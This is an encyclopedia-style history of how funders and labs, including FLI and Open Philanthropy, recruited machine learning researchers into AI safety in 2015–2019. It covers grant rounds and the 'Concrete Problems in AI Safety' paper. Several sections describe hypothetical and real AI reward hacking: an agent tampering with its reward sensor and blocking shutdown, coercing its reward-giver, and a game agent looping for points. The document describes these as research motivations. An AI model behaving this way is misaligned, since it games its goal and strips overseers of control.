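# Recruiting Machine Learning Researchers into AI Safety, 2015–2019

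## Why safety organisations wanted machine learning researchers

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of artificial intelligence in which systems learn from data, or by trial and error, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. AI safety is research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. Around 2014 very few people did both. Over the next five years a handful of funders, laboratories, university groups and nonprofits tried to recruit ML researchers from universities and companies to work on the risks of advanced AI. Much of the money and many of the recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

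Most recruiters were concerned about catastrophic risk, the risk that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of a civilisation. "Existential risk" is the narrower term, for human extinction or permanent ruin. They cared especially about alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. People disagreed about what else counted as AI safety, so estimates of the field's size depend a good deal on who made them.

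### The field around 2014

Nearly all early work on AI safety took place at two institutions. The older was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. The other was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It opened in 2005 with an initial term of three years, according to its *FHI Final Report*. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much wider audience.

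In an undated interview about the book, published on the Oxford Martin School's website, Bostrom guessed that "about six people" in the world were working on the control problem, by which he meant building a highly capable AI that respects what humans care about. He said an exact number was hard to give, and his guess presumably leaves out people who worked on forecasting or strategy.

Budgets are easier to check than headcounts. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), written by a guest author for AI Impacts, added up the spending of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. For organisations that also did other work, it estimated the relevant share from their mix of projects. On this count, MIRI and FHI spent $1.75 million between them in 2014 and did almost all the work in the field. The total rose to about $3.3 million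 in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme.

*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 write-up by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), lists MIRI's 2014 revenue as $1.24 million and FHI's 2013 budget as about $1 million. Together these exceed the earlier figure of $1.75 million, probably because FHI also studied other threats to human survival. The write-up also lists the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new volunteer-run outreach and research group in Boston led by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, which was about to distribute $10 million from Elon Musk.

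AI Impacts also has headcounts for the end of 2016. MIRI, still the largest technical group, had seven research fellows. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5. The best-known technical groups therefore had roughly a dozen people in total. The company numbers come from conversations and anecdotal hiring information, which DeepMind had not confirmed, and the count excludes anyone who worked on verification or transparency for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. The spending totals, however, include money that did not pay for research. Some of it went to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught workshops on reasoning and spent $920,000 in 2015.

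80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, put total funding for the field at well under $10 million a year in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016). In the organisation's fuller 2017 profile, Robert Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working directly on the problem. The profile drew on interviews with Bostrom, several researchers, MIRI's director and a major donor. Wiblin's estimate is hard to compare with Bostrom's figure of six because the profile covers strategy and policy as well as technical research, and the field had grown in between.

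The field was small and somewhat removed from the people who built AI. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI's research involved more mathematics, formal logic and formal philosophy than most work in ML, and AI Impacts said that MIRI's agenda placed little emphasis on deep learning. FHI did mostly what its staff called macrostrategy, the study of large questions about humanity's future, with only limited technical work. Some academics were sympathetic, among them Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, but their sympathy did not amount to a research programme. In his 2016 post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky observed that few of the people at the risk organisations had substantial experience in mainstream AI and ML research.

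### What deep learning changed

This distance mattered more because, by the middle of the decade, deep learning had become a strong candidate for the technology behind advanced AI. Deep learning trains large networks of simple units on examples or on feedback. DeepMind had used it to build a program that learned Atari games from the score alone, and then to build AlphaGo, which played Go. According to Wiblin's profile, AlphaGo beat a professional player for the first time in October 2015, won four games out of five against one of the best players in the world five months later, and some months after that won 60 games in a row against top professionals. Some experts had expected it to take at least another decade for a program to play Go this well.

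Karnofsky's post and a talk that Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, gave the following year together supply an argument for recruiting from ML. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, is the more explicit of the two about people. Put together, it runs like this:

1. AI powerful enough to pose a catastrophic risk could arrive within about 20 years.
2. If it comes that soon, its builders will probably use methods close to those of present-day ML.
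3. Its dangerous failures will then be failures of learning systems, such as the pursuit of a badly specified goal or erratic behaviour in situations unlike those in training.
4. To find such failures and try out remedies, one needs people who can build learning systems and experiment on them.
5. Hardly anyone working on AI risk could do this, while academic and industrial ML was full of people who could.

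Karnofsky had changed his mind about the step from an early arrival to familiar methods. He used to give a lot of weight to the idea that AI would look so different by the time it mattered that any technical work done now would be irrelevant. He did not reject this idea in general, but he came to think that it had much less force if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, and that this was the scenario to plan for. The argument for hiring ML researchers therefore depends on that scenario. Someone confident that powerful AI is a century away could accept everything else on the list and still see little reason to hire them now.

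Karnofsky used the Atari player to illustrate the kind of failure he had in mind. The program chooses joystick inputs to maximise its score, which it receives as a "reward". This works very well inside a video game. But a much more capable system that learned in the same way and acted in the real world might discover that it could get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward, and by preventing anyone from switching the system off or repairing the sensor. This would be a correct solution to the mathematical problem its designers set. The system might not behave this way until it was sophisticated enough to find that solution, so it could pass its tests and go wrong only after release. The research task is to design a learner that pursues the actual goal when it can observe that goal only indirectly.

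Dewey's more modest example was a picture of a panda, altered so that an image classifier gets it wrong. He added that this kind of fragility is only part of the alignment problem. But it was already a fashionable topic in ML, and it showed that a network trained to agree with human judgement could depart from it wildly. He also said that a lot of safety research can't be done without a certain level of AI capability, which is another reason to want people who can build working systems.

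Some of the researchers Dewey spoke to thought a separate effort was unnecessary because alignment was so bound up with making AI useful that engineers would solve it along the way. Others saw many open problems that nobody knew how to approach and thought work should already have begun. Most fell somewhere in between. Dewey argued that if the problems proved easier than expected, having built a research community would be no great loss. That is reasonable as far as money is concerned, but Karnofsky had worried that promoting the subject clumsily could do harm.

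Safety organisations could get the skills they needed by persuading established or rising ML researchers to take up safety work (conversion), or by teaching ML to people who were already worried about AI risk (retraining). Karnofsky leaned towards conversion, since he wanted leading researchers in AI and ML to play leading roles in thinking about the risks. The 80,000 Hours profile addressed readers who already cared about the problem and might still be choosing a career. It set a high bar for technical work, roughly the ability to complete a PhD at one of the top 20 programmes in computer science or a similar subject.

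### The case for spending money on it

In his post, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority for 2016, and he judged it by the three criteria the organisation applied to all its causes.

His argument for the problem's importance was based on what he called transformative AI, which would bring about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was moderately confident that the chance of its arriving within 20 years was at least 10%, and highly confident that it was at least 1%. He expected the consequences to be good on the whole, but thought they could be catastrophic if somebody misused the technology or a system accidentally pursued the wrong goal. Because he expected people to take precautions, he did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall. He reasoned that even a modest probability mattered because the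 stakes were enormous, and conceded that much of his argument was open to debate.

Karnofsky could point to the small size of the field, described above, as evidence that it was neglected. Musk, the only other large private donor, had turned his attention to OpenAI, and government funders seemed to be heavily constrained. Karnofsky acknowledged that AI laboratories might end up doing all the useful work themselves, which would make his spending unnecessary.

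Karnofsky's main reservation had long been tractability, meaning whether money could achieve anything. He now thought there were problems worth working on: getting systems to learn human values, making their decisions easier to understand, making them robust when circumstances change, and getting them to recognise when they are likely to be wrong. Open Philanthropy's 2015 write-up had already included several of these, which came from its advisers Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, both ML researchers. Karnofsky also thought that even if none of this early research proved useful, it would leave behind more technically trained people who had thought about the risks. He was therefore interested in "pipeline building", by which he meant fellowships and similar programmes for people who would know both ML and the concerns about advanced AI. This is a rather forgiving standard of success, since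 almost any growth in numbers would seem to meet it, but he added that the people he supported should be doing good and plausibly useful work.

He found few grants that were ready to make. The bigger commitment that year was senior staff time, which he considered scarcer than money. Wiblin's profile also describes a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers in 2017. Spending in those years was therefore low at least partly because there were too few people to fund.

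### Why ML researchers stayed away

Reputation was one reason. In the Oxford Martin School interview, Bostrom said a "crackpot factor" had long put academics off the subject. The problem remained when his book came out. A Financial Times article on Bostrom reported that some AI experts accused him of alarmism, and quoted an Oxford academic who would not put runaway superintelligence among the ten greatest threats to humanity. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* collected press articles suggesting that Musk and Stephen Hawking might be frightened, but people who built AI, such as Andrew Ng of Baidu, were not. The post responded with a list of prominent researchers who had voiced concern, including Russell and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. It also argued that the two sides disagreed less than they appeared to, because leaders of the AI risk movement accepted the sceptics' usual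 points that human-level AI is far off and that banning AI research would be foolish.

Karnofsky's conversations with researchers suggest that indifference was more common than hostility. Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI and ML researchers to talk, making a particular effort to include likely critics, and 25 agreed. About three-quarters were tenure-track academics or senior people at private laboratories. Karnofsky found fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, and most of those he spoke to had not spent much time on the question. The sample probably understates scepticism a little, since a few well-known researchers whom he suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk.

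A researcher who did take an interest had little to gain professionally. Karnofsky thought that the culture and institutions of AI and ML gave people hardly any incentive to engage with the risks. Dewey explained that ML academics publish mainly at conferences, which count for more than journals. He described a chicken-and-egg problem in which a doctoral student who wanted to work on alignment needed a professor willing to supervise the topic and a venue where others would discuss it, while professors needed interested students and workshops needed both professors and students.

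Nonprofits and universities that wanted ML talent also had to compete with DeepMind and OpenAI on pay. AI Impacts put the yearly cost of a safety researcher at an industrial laboratory at about $300,000, including overheads and computing, which it called a very loose approximation. A researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much as before. Several key people had moved from MIRI, FHI and FLI to DeepMind and OpenAI, which raised the field's recorded spending without necessarily adding much to its output.

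### Dewey's plan

Dewey had left a job at Google to work with Bostrom in Oxford before he moved into grantmaking. In his 2017 talk he asked the audience to imagine two worlds. In one, transformative AI comes as a surprise and hardly anyone has spent a career thinking about its long-term consequences. In the other, such people have existed for years, in lively fields where they criticise each other's work. He thought a good outcome was much more likely in the second, so Open Philanthropy's strategy was field-building, meaning spending intended to increase the number or quality of researchers in a field rather than to buy particular results. The strategy was also practical, because a funder can't test which grants improve the long-term future but can at least track whether a field is growing. Dewey admitted he wasn't certain that growth was the right aim.

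Dewey said he did not know how to build a field for AI strategy, because no academic discipline already contained the right people. Alignment looked easier because people with the right skills were already in AI and ML departments, and philanthropy could pay for the professors, students and workshops, which all depended on one another. Open Philanthropy had begun with large grants to senior academics and smaller planning grants to others, and had held a trial workshop where grantees and potential grantees gave talks on alignment. Dewey's staff spent a lot of time with each professor because the problems the staff cared about were unusual and hard to explain. Even so, finding common ground had been easier than he expected.

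Dewey had the most hope for doctoral students. He argued that they were a good investment, even if powerful AI came early, because they already had many of the skills and would have years to try different approaches. Open Philanthropy had so far supported students mainly through their professors. It hoped to offer its first fellowship for them in the autumn, and Dewey expected to revise the fellowship along the way.

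## The Future of Life Institute's grants of 2015

Before he joined Open Philanthropy, Dewey helped run the first large programme to pay mainstream academics for research on AI safety. FLI organised it, mostly with Musk's money, and announced 37 grants in July 2015. FLI was trying to address the field's poor reputation and lack of funding, two of the reasons ML researchers stayed away from it.

### The conference and the open letter

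The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began with a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the purpose was to bring leading builders of AI together with experts in economics, law and ethics, and to identify promising research directions. FLI kept the press out, and nobody could share a participant's remarks without permission. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Musk, all three founders of DeepMind and the ML researcher Thomas Dietterich among the guests. People who already studied AI risk also came. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Bostrom spoke about the future of research on superintelligence safety.

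Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, had helped pay for the meeting, and that it led to a set of research priorities. FLI published these later in January with an open letter. According to the letter, AI researchers had rightly concentrated on making AI effective, and had succeeded well enough that it was now time to study how to make it robust and beneficial as well. A researcher could accept this modest claim without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe. The examples in the priorities document came from economics, law and philosophy as well as from computer security and AI itself.

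The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, according to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Musk committed $10 million and gave their agreement as his reason. Within weeks, FLI invited researchers to apply for the first $6 million. Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, passed the invitation on to its readers.

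### How FLI chose the projects

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) set out the rules in its *Grants RFP [request for proposals] Overview* (2015). It offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, each for a small group working for up to three years. It also offered centre grants of $500,000 to $1.5 million for new research centres on AI policy. FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science and the rest on policy, law, ethics, economics and education.

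Proposals had to be about making AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. Dewey explained the distinction to Vanian (2015, *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*) by comparing AI research to a nuclear power plant, where one engineer tries to make the reactor more efficient and another makes sure it doesn't blow up. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable. Such research could address advanced AI directly, or a present-day problem whose solution was likely to be an important first step. FLI also wanted to support work that conventional funders would not, and thought a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) or the defence research agency DARPA.

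FLI selected proposals in two stages. By 1 March, applicants for project grants sent in a summary of 300 to 500 words, a short draft budget and a CV. FLI did not ask for earlier publications on the subject, because it wanted people to enter areas they had not had the chance to work in before. A review panel screened these submissions and invited the best applicants to send a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals confidentially, and a panel of scientists then ranked them and adjusted the budgets.

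At the end of March, Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that about 300 teams had applied for about $100 million in total. The panel invited roughly a quarter of them to the second stage. About half of these finalists must therefore have won a grant.

Open Philanthropy had followed the process from the start because it was considering adding its own money. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains its reasons. Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first proposals with the help of Dario Amodei, and concluded that $6 million would leave promising projects without funding. Open Philanthropy eventually contributed $1,186,000. This also solved a problem with Musk's gift, which FLI had to spend in equal parts over three years. Most applicants wanted an even amount each year, so any project shorter than three years would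 have left some of the money unspent.

Amodei also joined the review panel, where he argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second stage. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy thought the ten would probably have failed at the first stage without him.

One of the faults in the process may have hindered the recruitment of ML researchers. On the advice of its expert reviewers, FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. A small grant may not be worth the effort of writing a long proposal for a busy professor. Some applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between the stages. Open Philanthropy suspected that this partly explained why deep learning researchers, whose skills safety organisations most wanted, were somewhat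 under-represented among the winners.

FLI announced awards of about $7 million on 1 July. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives the total as $6.5 million, perhaps because the earlier figure was for recommended awards. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint policy centre at Oxford and Cambridge. More than a fifth of the money went to someone already central to the field.

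### What the ML researchers proposed

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarises the projects. Four of the summaries show what academics in ML and neighbouring parts of AI proposed to do.

Dietterich, who taught at Oregon State University and was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wanted to study "unknown unknowns", aspects of the world that a system's designers had not anticipated. AI systems commonly decide by weighing each possible outcome by its probability, but they can weigh only the outcomes in their model. Dietterich planned algorithms that would detect unexpected changes and request human help. They would also rule out unsafe outcomes before looking for the most useful action. He said the grant would "launch" work on the problem, which suggests the subject was new to him, though he may have meant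 it was new to AI research as a whole.

Percy Liang of Stanford listed three weaknesses of ML systems in his project summary. They learn to reproduce the outputs in their training data without learning the human values behind them. Their designers prepare them for a single set of test conditions, so a self-driving car that does well in most conditions might do arbitrarily badly in a natural disaster. And most systems can't detect when their assumptions have failed, so they keep making predictions about inputs far outside their scope. Liang proposed to work on all three weaknesses and hoped to lay foundations for systems that are safe by design. He mentioned no earlier safety work of his own in the summary.

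Stefano Ermon, also at Stanford, worked on a more technical problem. A system that acts under uncertainty has to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a pedestrian will step into the road. Exact calculation is too slow for complex environments, and faster approximate methods usually do not guarantee accuracy. Ermon wanted a fast method that would also certify how accurate its answer was. He did not mention earlier safety work either, and a researcher in probabilistic reasoning might want such a method regardless of his views on AI risk.

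Stuart Russell is the clearest example of an applicant who was already concerned about advanced AI. His project was about systems that learn what people want by watching what they do. Such a system has to allow for human limitations. He pointed out that people's failure to cure cancer doesn't mean they don't care about it. The system also has limited time to deliberate, so it must decide when to stop and act.

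Other winners had been working on AI risk for some time. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received a grant to study, among other things, how to design a system with no incentive to resist correction by its programmers. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced a grant of $49,310, which helped pay for one part-time researcher at AI Impacts.

### Open Philanthropy's evaluation

Open Philanthropy assessed the projects after they had run for about a year and a half. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) relies largely on the impressions of Dewey and Lempel. Both were insiders, since Dewey had helped administer the grants and Lempel had worked on the final budgets. FLI's staff also reviewed the text before publication. Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects to avoid damaging anyone's reputation unfairly, so readers can't compare its judgements with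 the research.

| Group | Grants | Open Philanthropy's view |
|---|---|---|
| Projects especially likely to help the field grow | 4 | Dewey's own selection |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Unlikely to have happened without FLI's programme; Open Philanthropy might have paid for them itself |
| Policy and strategy projects | 6 | At least some might well have happened anyway; Open Philanthropy would probably not have paid for them |
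| People and organisations in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
| CFAR and SPARC, a summer programme run by CFAR | 2 | Likely to be valuable; Open Philanthropy later supported both |

These groups cover at most 29 of the 37 grants, so at least eight are not in the table. Dewey had little confidence in his judgements, because nobody at Open Philanthropy had studied the projects in depth. Even by his assessment, only 13 grants, about a third of the total, looked clearly promising as additions to the field.

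FLI reported that the programme had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and to 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy quoted these figures only as a rough guide to how many researchers had come across ideas about AI safety. They can't support much more than that, because attending a workshop takes little commitment and a count of papers doesn't show whether researchers would have written them without the grants.

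About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to add money, although FLI might have funded some of them anyway by making other grants smaller. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy thought its money had probably added little to the wider benefits, such as making safety research look more legitimate, since FLI would have gone ahead without it. Lempel considered the results worth the money but was less sure they were worth the considerable time he had spent.

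Some effects went beyond the funded projects. One grant supported a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt ran at a major ML conference in 2016. An NSF official contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for wording similar to FLI's in one of the agency's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him might have more influence on government funders than it had thought. That influence could matter a good deal, since government agencies can sustain a research field for longer than a single donor can. But Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grants had anything to do with the official contacting Russell. It had even less evidence for its suggestion that a DARPA programme on explainable AI might be connected with the publicity around the grants.

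The small budgets surprised the evaluators. Many projects ran for three years on an average of around $60,000 a year, less than the evaluators would have expected one graduate student to cost. FLI's advice to keep requests below $100,000 presumably contributed to the low budgets.

### The problem of relabelling

Open Philanthropy also became somewhat more concerned about relabelling, in which researchers describe work they would have done anyway as AI safety research in order to get funding for it.

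The Future of Life Institute (FLI) anticipated that researchers might repackage fairly mainstream AI programmes to suit its call. In *An International Request for Proposals*, a list of questions and answers for applicants, FLI said that it was very sensitive to "fishing for money" and would not fund such proposals or renew a grant made to one by mistake. The worry persisted despite this explicit rule and two stages of expert review.

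Relabelling is hard for funders to detect because it depends on what the researcher would have done without the money. Applicants know most about this, but they have an obvious stake in the answer. Even they may not know, since people's plans are often vague and an interest that starts with a grant can become genuine.

The subject matter doesn't help much either. Verification and computer security were established research areas long before anyone offered money for AI safety, and FLI invited work on both. André Platzer had already built a verification tool called KeYmaera, which had been used in a safety analysis of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. He proposed to extend it to systems that contain AI. This could accurately be described either as the continuation of an existing programme or as FLI finding a safety expert and persuading him to turn to AI. Platzer was open about what he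 was building on, and nothing in the evaluation suggests that Open Philanthropy had his project in mind. In Dewey's example of a power plant, separate engineers work on efficiency and safety, but in ML the same work often serves both purposes. For example, a classifier that can detect when it is likely to be wrong is both safer and a better product.

A stricter rule would have a drawback, because FLI wanted newcomers, and good newcomers bring skills from their previous work. Someone who proposes a complete break with that work has no relevant record, while someone who stays close to it may be relabelling it. FLI asked finalists to explain how the proposal fitted into their present research, but a close fit could be evidence of either competence or relabelling. Later progress reports can show that a grantee did what he promised, but not whether he would have done it without the grant. Small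 grants probably make this problem worse, because a laboratory can more easily absorb a sum that won't pay for one student into its existing work than build a new line of research on it.

Relabelled research may still be useful, and a professor who accepts safety money may meet people who change his mind. But if he goes on exactly as before, the grant has failed to recruit him. The eight grants to people in effective altruism probably also changed little, since the recipients sincerely cared about AI risk and would have done similar work anyway. The difference the programme made therefore depended mainly on researchers who were able to work on safety but would not have done so unprompted.

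In 2015, Open Philanthropy thought that some of the winners could fairly easily have found money elsewhere. It did not regard this as a major concern, because it also wanted the programme as a whole to succeed and talented applicants to stay interested. That argument is reasonable for a first attempt, when getting academics to apply at all is an achievement, but it becomes weaker each time a funder repeats the exercise.

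### The 2018 round

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened a second competition in December 2017. *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) explained that the field had grown considerably since 2015, but that many of the new groups and funders concentrated on immediate or fairly short-term issues. FLI therefore limited the new round to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform humans, or learn to outperform them, on all cognitive tasks. A proposal had to deal with AGI directly or explain why the work was "a necessary stepping stone" towards making AGI safe and beneficial. FLI kept the two-stage selection and repeated its warning about fishing for money.

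This time 181 teams applied and asked for $47 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). FLI made ten grants totaling $2 million, again from Musk's original gift. About one applicant in 18 succeeded, compared with one in eight in 2015.

*$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the winners. Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University received the largest grants, $276,000 each. Dafoe's funded a programme on AI governance, and Hutter's funded a mathematical study of how to control a general AI. Owain Evans of Oxford, who had also won a grant in 2015, received $225,000. Other grants went to academics in established fields, including Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford ($250,000), who worked on robots that learn people's preferences, and Peter Stone of the University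 of Texas ($200,000).

The narrower call partly addresses the relabelling problem. Applicants could no longer qualify simply by making present-day systems more reliable, and had to give an argument about AGI that experts could examine. But the stepping-stone clause still let in work on other subjects if the applicant could connect it to AGI, which a skilled relabeller is good at doing. Stone's project was on "ad hoc teamwork", in which agents have to cooperate without agreeing beforehand how to do it. The abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* describes this as an area that had already emerged, and justifies the project by predicting that machines will one day act on their own for long periods. The prediction is plausible, but it can't show whether Stone would have done the same research without FLI's money.

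Ermon's second grant is just as hard to interpret. In 2015 he proposed to improve probabilistic reasoning. In 2018 he received $100,000 for a project on value alignment, in which a system infers goals from behaviour. Perhaps the first grant had drawn him further into AI safety, as FLI had hoped. He may also have been responding to a change in what FLI asked for.

A narrow call for proposals also favours people who already think about AGI, because they can easily meet its conditions, while an ML researcher who is only curious may not apply. FLI could therefore reduce relabelling but recruit fewer people from outside the field. Funding people early in their careers, as FLI later did with PhD fellowships, is one way to avoid this trade-off, because a student who has not yet chosen a topic has much less existing work to relabel.

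## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the conference workshops

FLI's 2015 research priorities only briefly discussed how ML systems might go wrong. In June 2016, six researchers published a much longer discussion, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). It described five problems that an ML researcher could start on straight away and suggested experiments for each. The paper is a technical survey, but the six also hoped it would bring people into the field. In the same week, one of them helped run the first of several workshops on reliable ML at major conferences.

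### The authors and the readers they wanted

The two lead authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, and their coauthor Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. An ML researcher who had never heard of MIRI would have respected all of these institutions.

In a blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that four of the paper's six authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy, which funded work on AI risk. He recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know what research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. This was useful to professors thinking of applying for money, but it would have been just as useful to someone who wanted to relabel existing work.

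Amodei explained his reasons in two interviews. Conn (2016) published the first in *Transcript* in August 2016, soon after Amodei had moved to OpenAI. While working on speech recognition, Amodei had noticed that a system could be almost as good as a person on clear recordings of American speakers but terrible on accented or noisy ones. When he looked for research on such failures, he found it scattered across largely unrelated literatures, much of it older than the recent advances in neural networks. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who came from outside ML, and found them thought-provoking. He wanted to do something in between, on systems that already existed or soon would.

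Amodei was blunter a year later, when he spoke to Wiblin (2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). He had been unhappy that the AI safety community discussed advanced AI so abstractly that nobody could act on what it said. He also thought ML researchers were "a little bit confused". Most of them took AI safety to be about machines that turn on their makers out of malice, or worried that talking about safety would encourage this fear. Even at OpenAI, many of his colleagues cared about safety in the long run but doubted that anyone could usefully work on it yet. He said he had been trying to change that with the paper.

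His co-authors described similar aims. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wrote on Google's research blog that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that it was essential to ground the concerns in real ML research. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said they hoped the paper would inspire more people to work on AI safety, at OpenAI or elsewhere.

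### The five problems

Amodei and his co-authors defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of an AI system. They sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. Side effects and reward hacking happen when the designer gives the system the wrong objective (the quantity it tries to maximise). Scalable oversight deals with objectives that are right but impractical to check often, usually because they depend on a person's judgement. Safe exploration and distributional shift involve harm from the learning process even when the objective is right. They illustrated all five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

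| Problem | How the cleaning robot might go wrong | An experiment the authors proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster | Give an agent a simple goal in a toy world full of obstacles, and test whether it learns to avoid them without explicit instructions |
| Avoiding reward hacking | It earns reward for seeing no mess, so it shuts its eyes | Build simulated worlds where an agent can distort its own perceptions, and look for learning methods that still achieve the real goal |
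| Scalable oversight | It can't keep asking people what belongs to them, so it throws away a phone | Give the reward on only 10% of attempts at a simple control task, and test whether the agent learns nearly as fast |
| Safe exploration | It tries out ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket | Build a set of toy worlds with varied dangers that a clever agent could predict |
| Robustness to distributional shift | It cleans an office with harsh methods it learned on a factory floor | Train a speech recogniser on standard recordings, and make it judge correctly how uncertain it is about noisy or accented speech |

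"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned general worries into research questions, as in its discussion of side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box has no incentive to avoid breaking a vase in its path. Its designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a real office contains too many things to list. A more general solution is to penalise any change to the environment. If s₀ is the state of the room at the start and sᵢ is its state now, the penalty would depend on the distance between them, d(sᵢ, s₀).

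This simple version fails because the robot would resist every change to the room, including changes that people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, so that only the changes the robot caused count. But doing nothing isn't always harmless, for example if the robot stops while carrying something heavy. The result also depends on how one measures distance, since a spinning fan could count either as constant or as constantly changing. A doctoral student could work on any of these problems without first forming an opinion about superintelligence.

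Amodei soon had an example of reward hacking from a working system. He told Wiblin about a program playing a boat-racing game in which it earned points for passing targets along the course. The program found a small lagoon with many targets, where it could circle collecting points and never finish the race.

### How the paper appealed to ML researchers

The word "accident" comes from ordinary engineering. It implies no malice and covers anything from a broken vase to a catastrophe. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective. They thought people could discuss accidents productively without these scenarios, which tended to lead to imprecise speculation. Near the end of the paper, they described the work of FHI and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community" and called MIRI's work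 more philosophical than their own.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also emphasized that ML researchers had already worked on some of these problems. It cited at least 170 works and devoted much of its discussion of safe exploration and distributional shift to earlier research. Researchers in those areas would have found their own subject described as part of AI safety. The paper added that some of the solutions, such as agents that learn well from occasional feedback, would be useful for reasons other than safety.

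According to the blogger jefftk's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei thought that safety research in general should be valuable simply as ML research, because this would keep it tied to experiments and make it more likely to matter later. jefftk asked why anyone should do this work for altruistic reasons if industry also wants systems that do what people intend. Amodei replied that safety is a difficult area with more benefit in the long run than in the short run, so it will tend to get too little investment. He added that ML had many more promising directions than researchers, so what people explored depended heavily on what interested them. If he was right, a persuasive paper could redirect research with fairly little effort.

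"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still covers the concern about advanced AI. Its section on reward hacking describes much the same sensor tampering as Karnofsky had, and notes that an agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm a person who supplies its reward. Amodei told Wiblin that he had looked for problems with both a short-term and a long-term version. His short-term example of distributional shift was a Google photo app that labelled a Black person as a gorilla, after training on photos that mostly showed white people. In the long-term version, somebody trains a general AI in a simulation and then releases it into the real world.

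A researcher could work on the short-term versions of the paper's problems for years without accepting or even hearing the argument about catastrophe. This made the paper easy to agree with, though critics later argued that this kind of framing had diluted the field.

The reception was better than Amodei had expected. He told Conn's podcast that even Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had spoken out against long-term worries, had welcomed the paper in the press. Amodei thought sceptics like Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness, and that the paper gave them problems they could write papers about. People concerned about long-term risk also liked it. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, published on FLI's website, Krakovna (2016), who had commented on the manuscript, called it a milestone. A co-founder of Anthropic, which Amodei and Olah later helped to start, recalled that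 it seemed to be the first mainstream AI safety paper.

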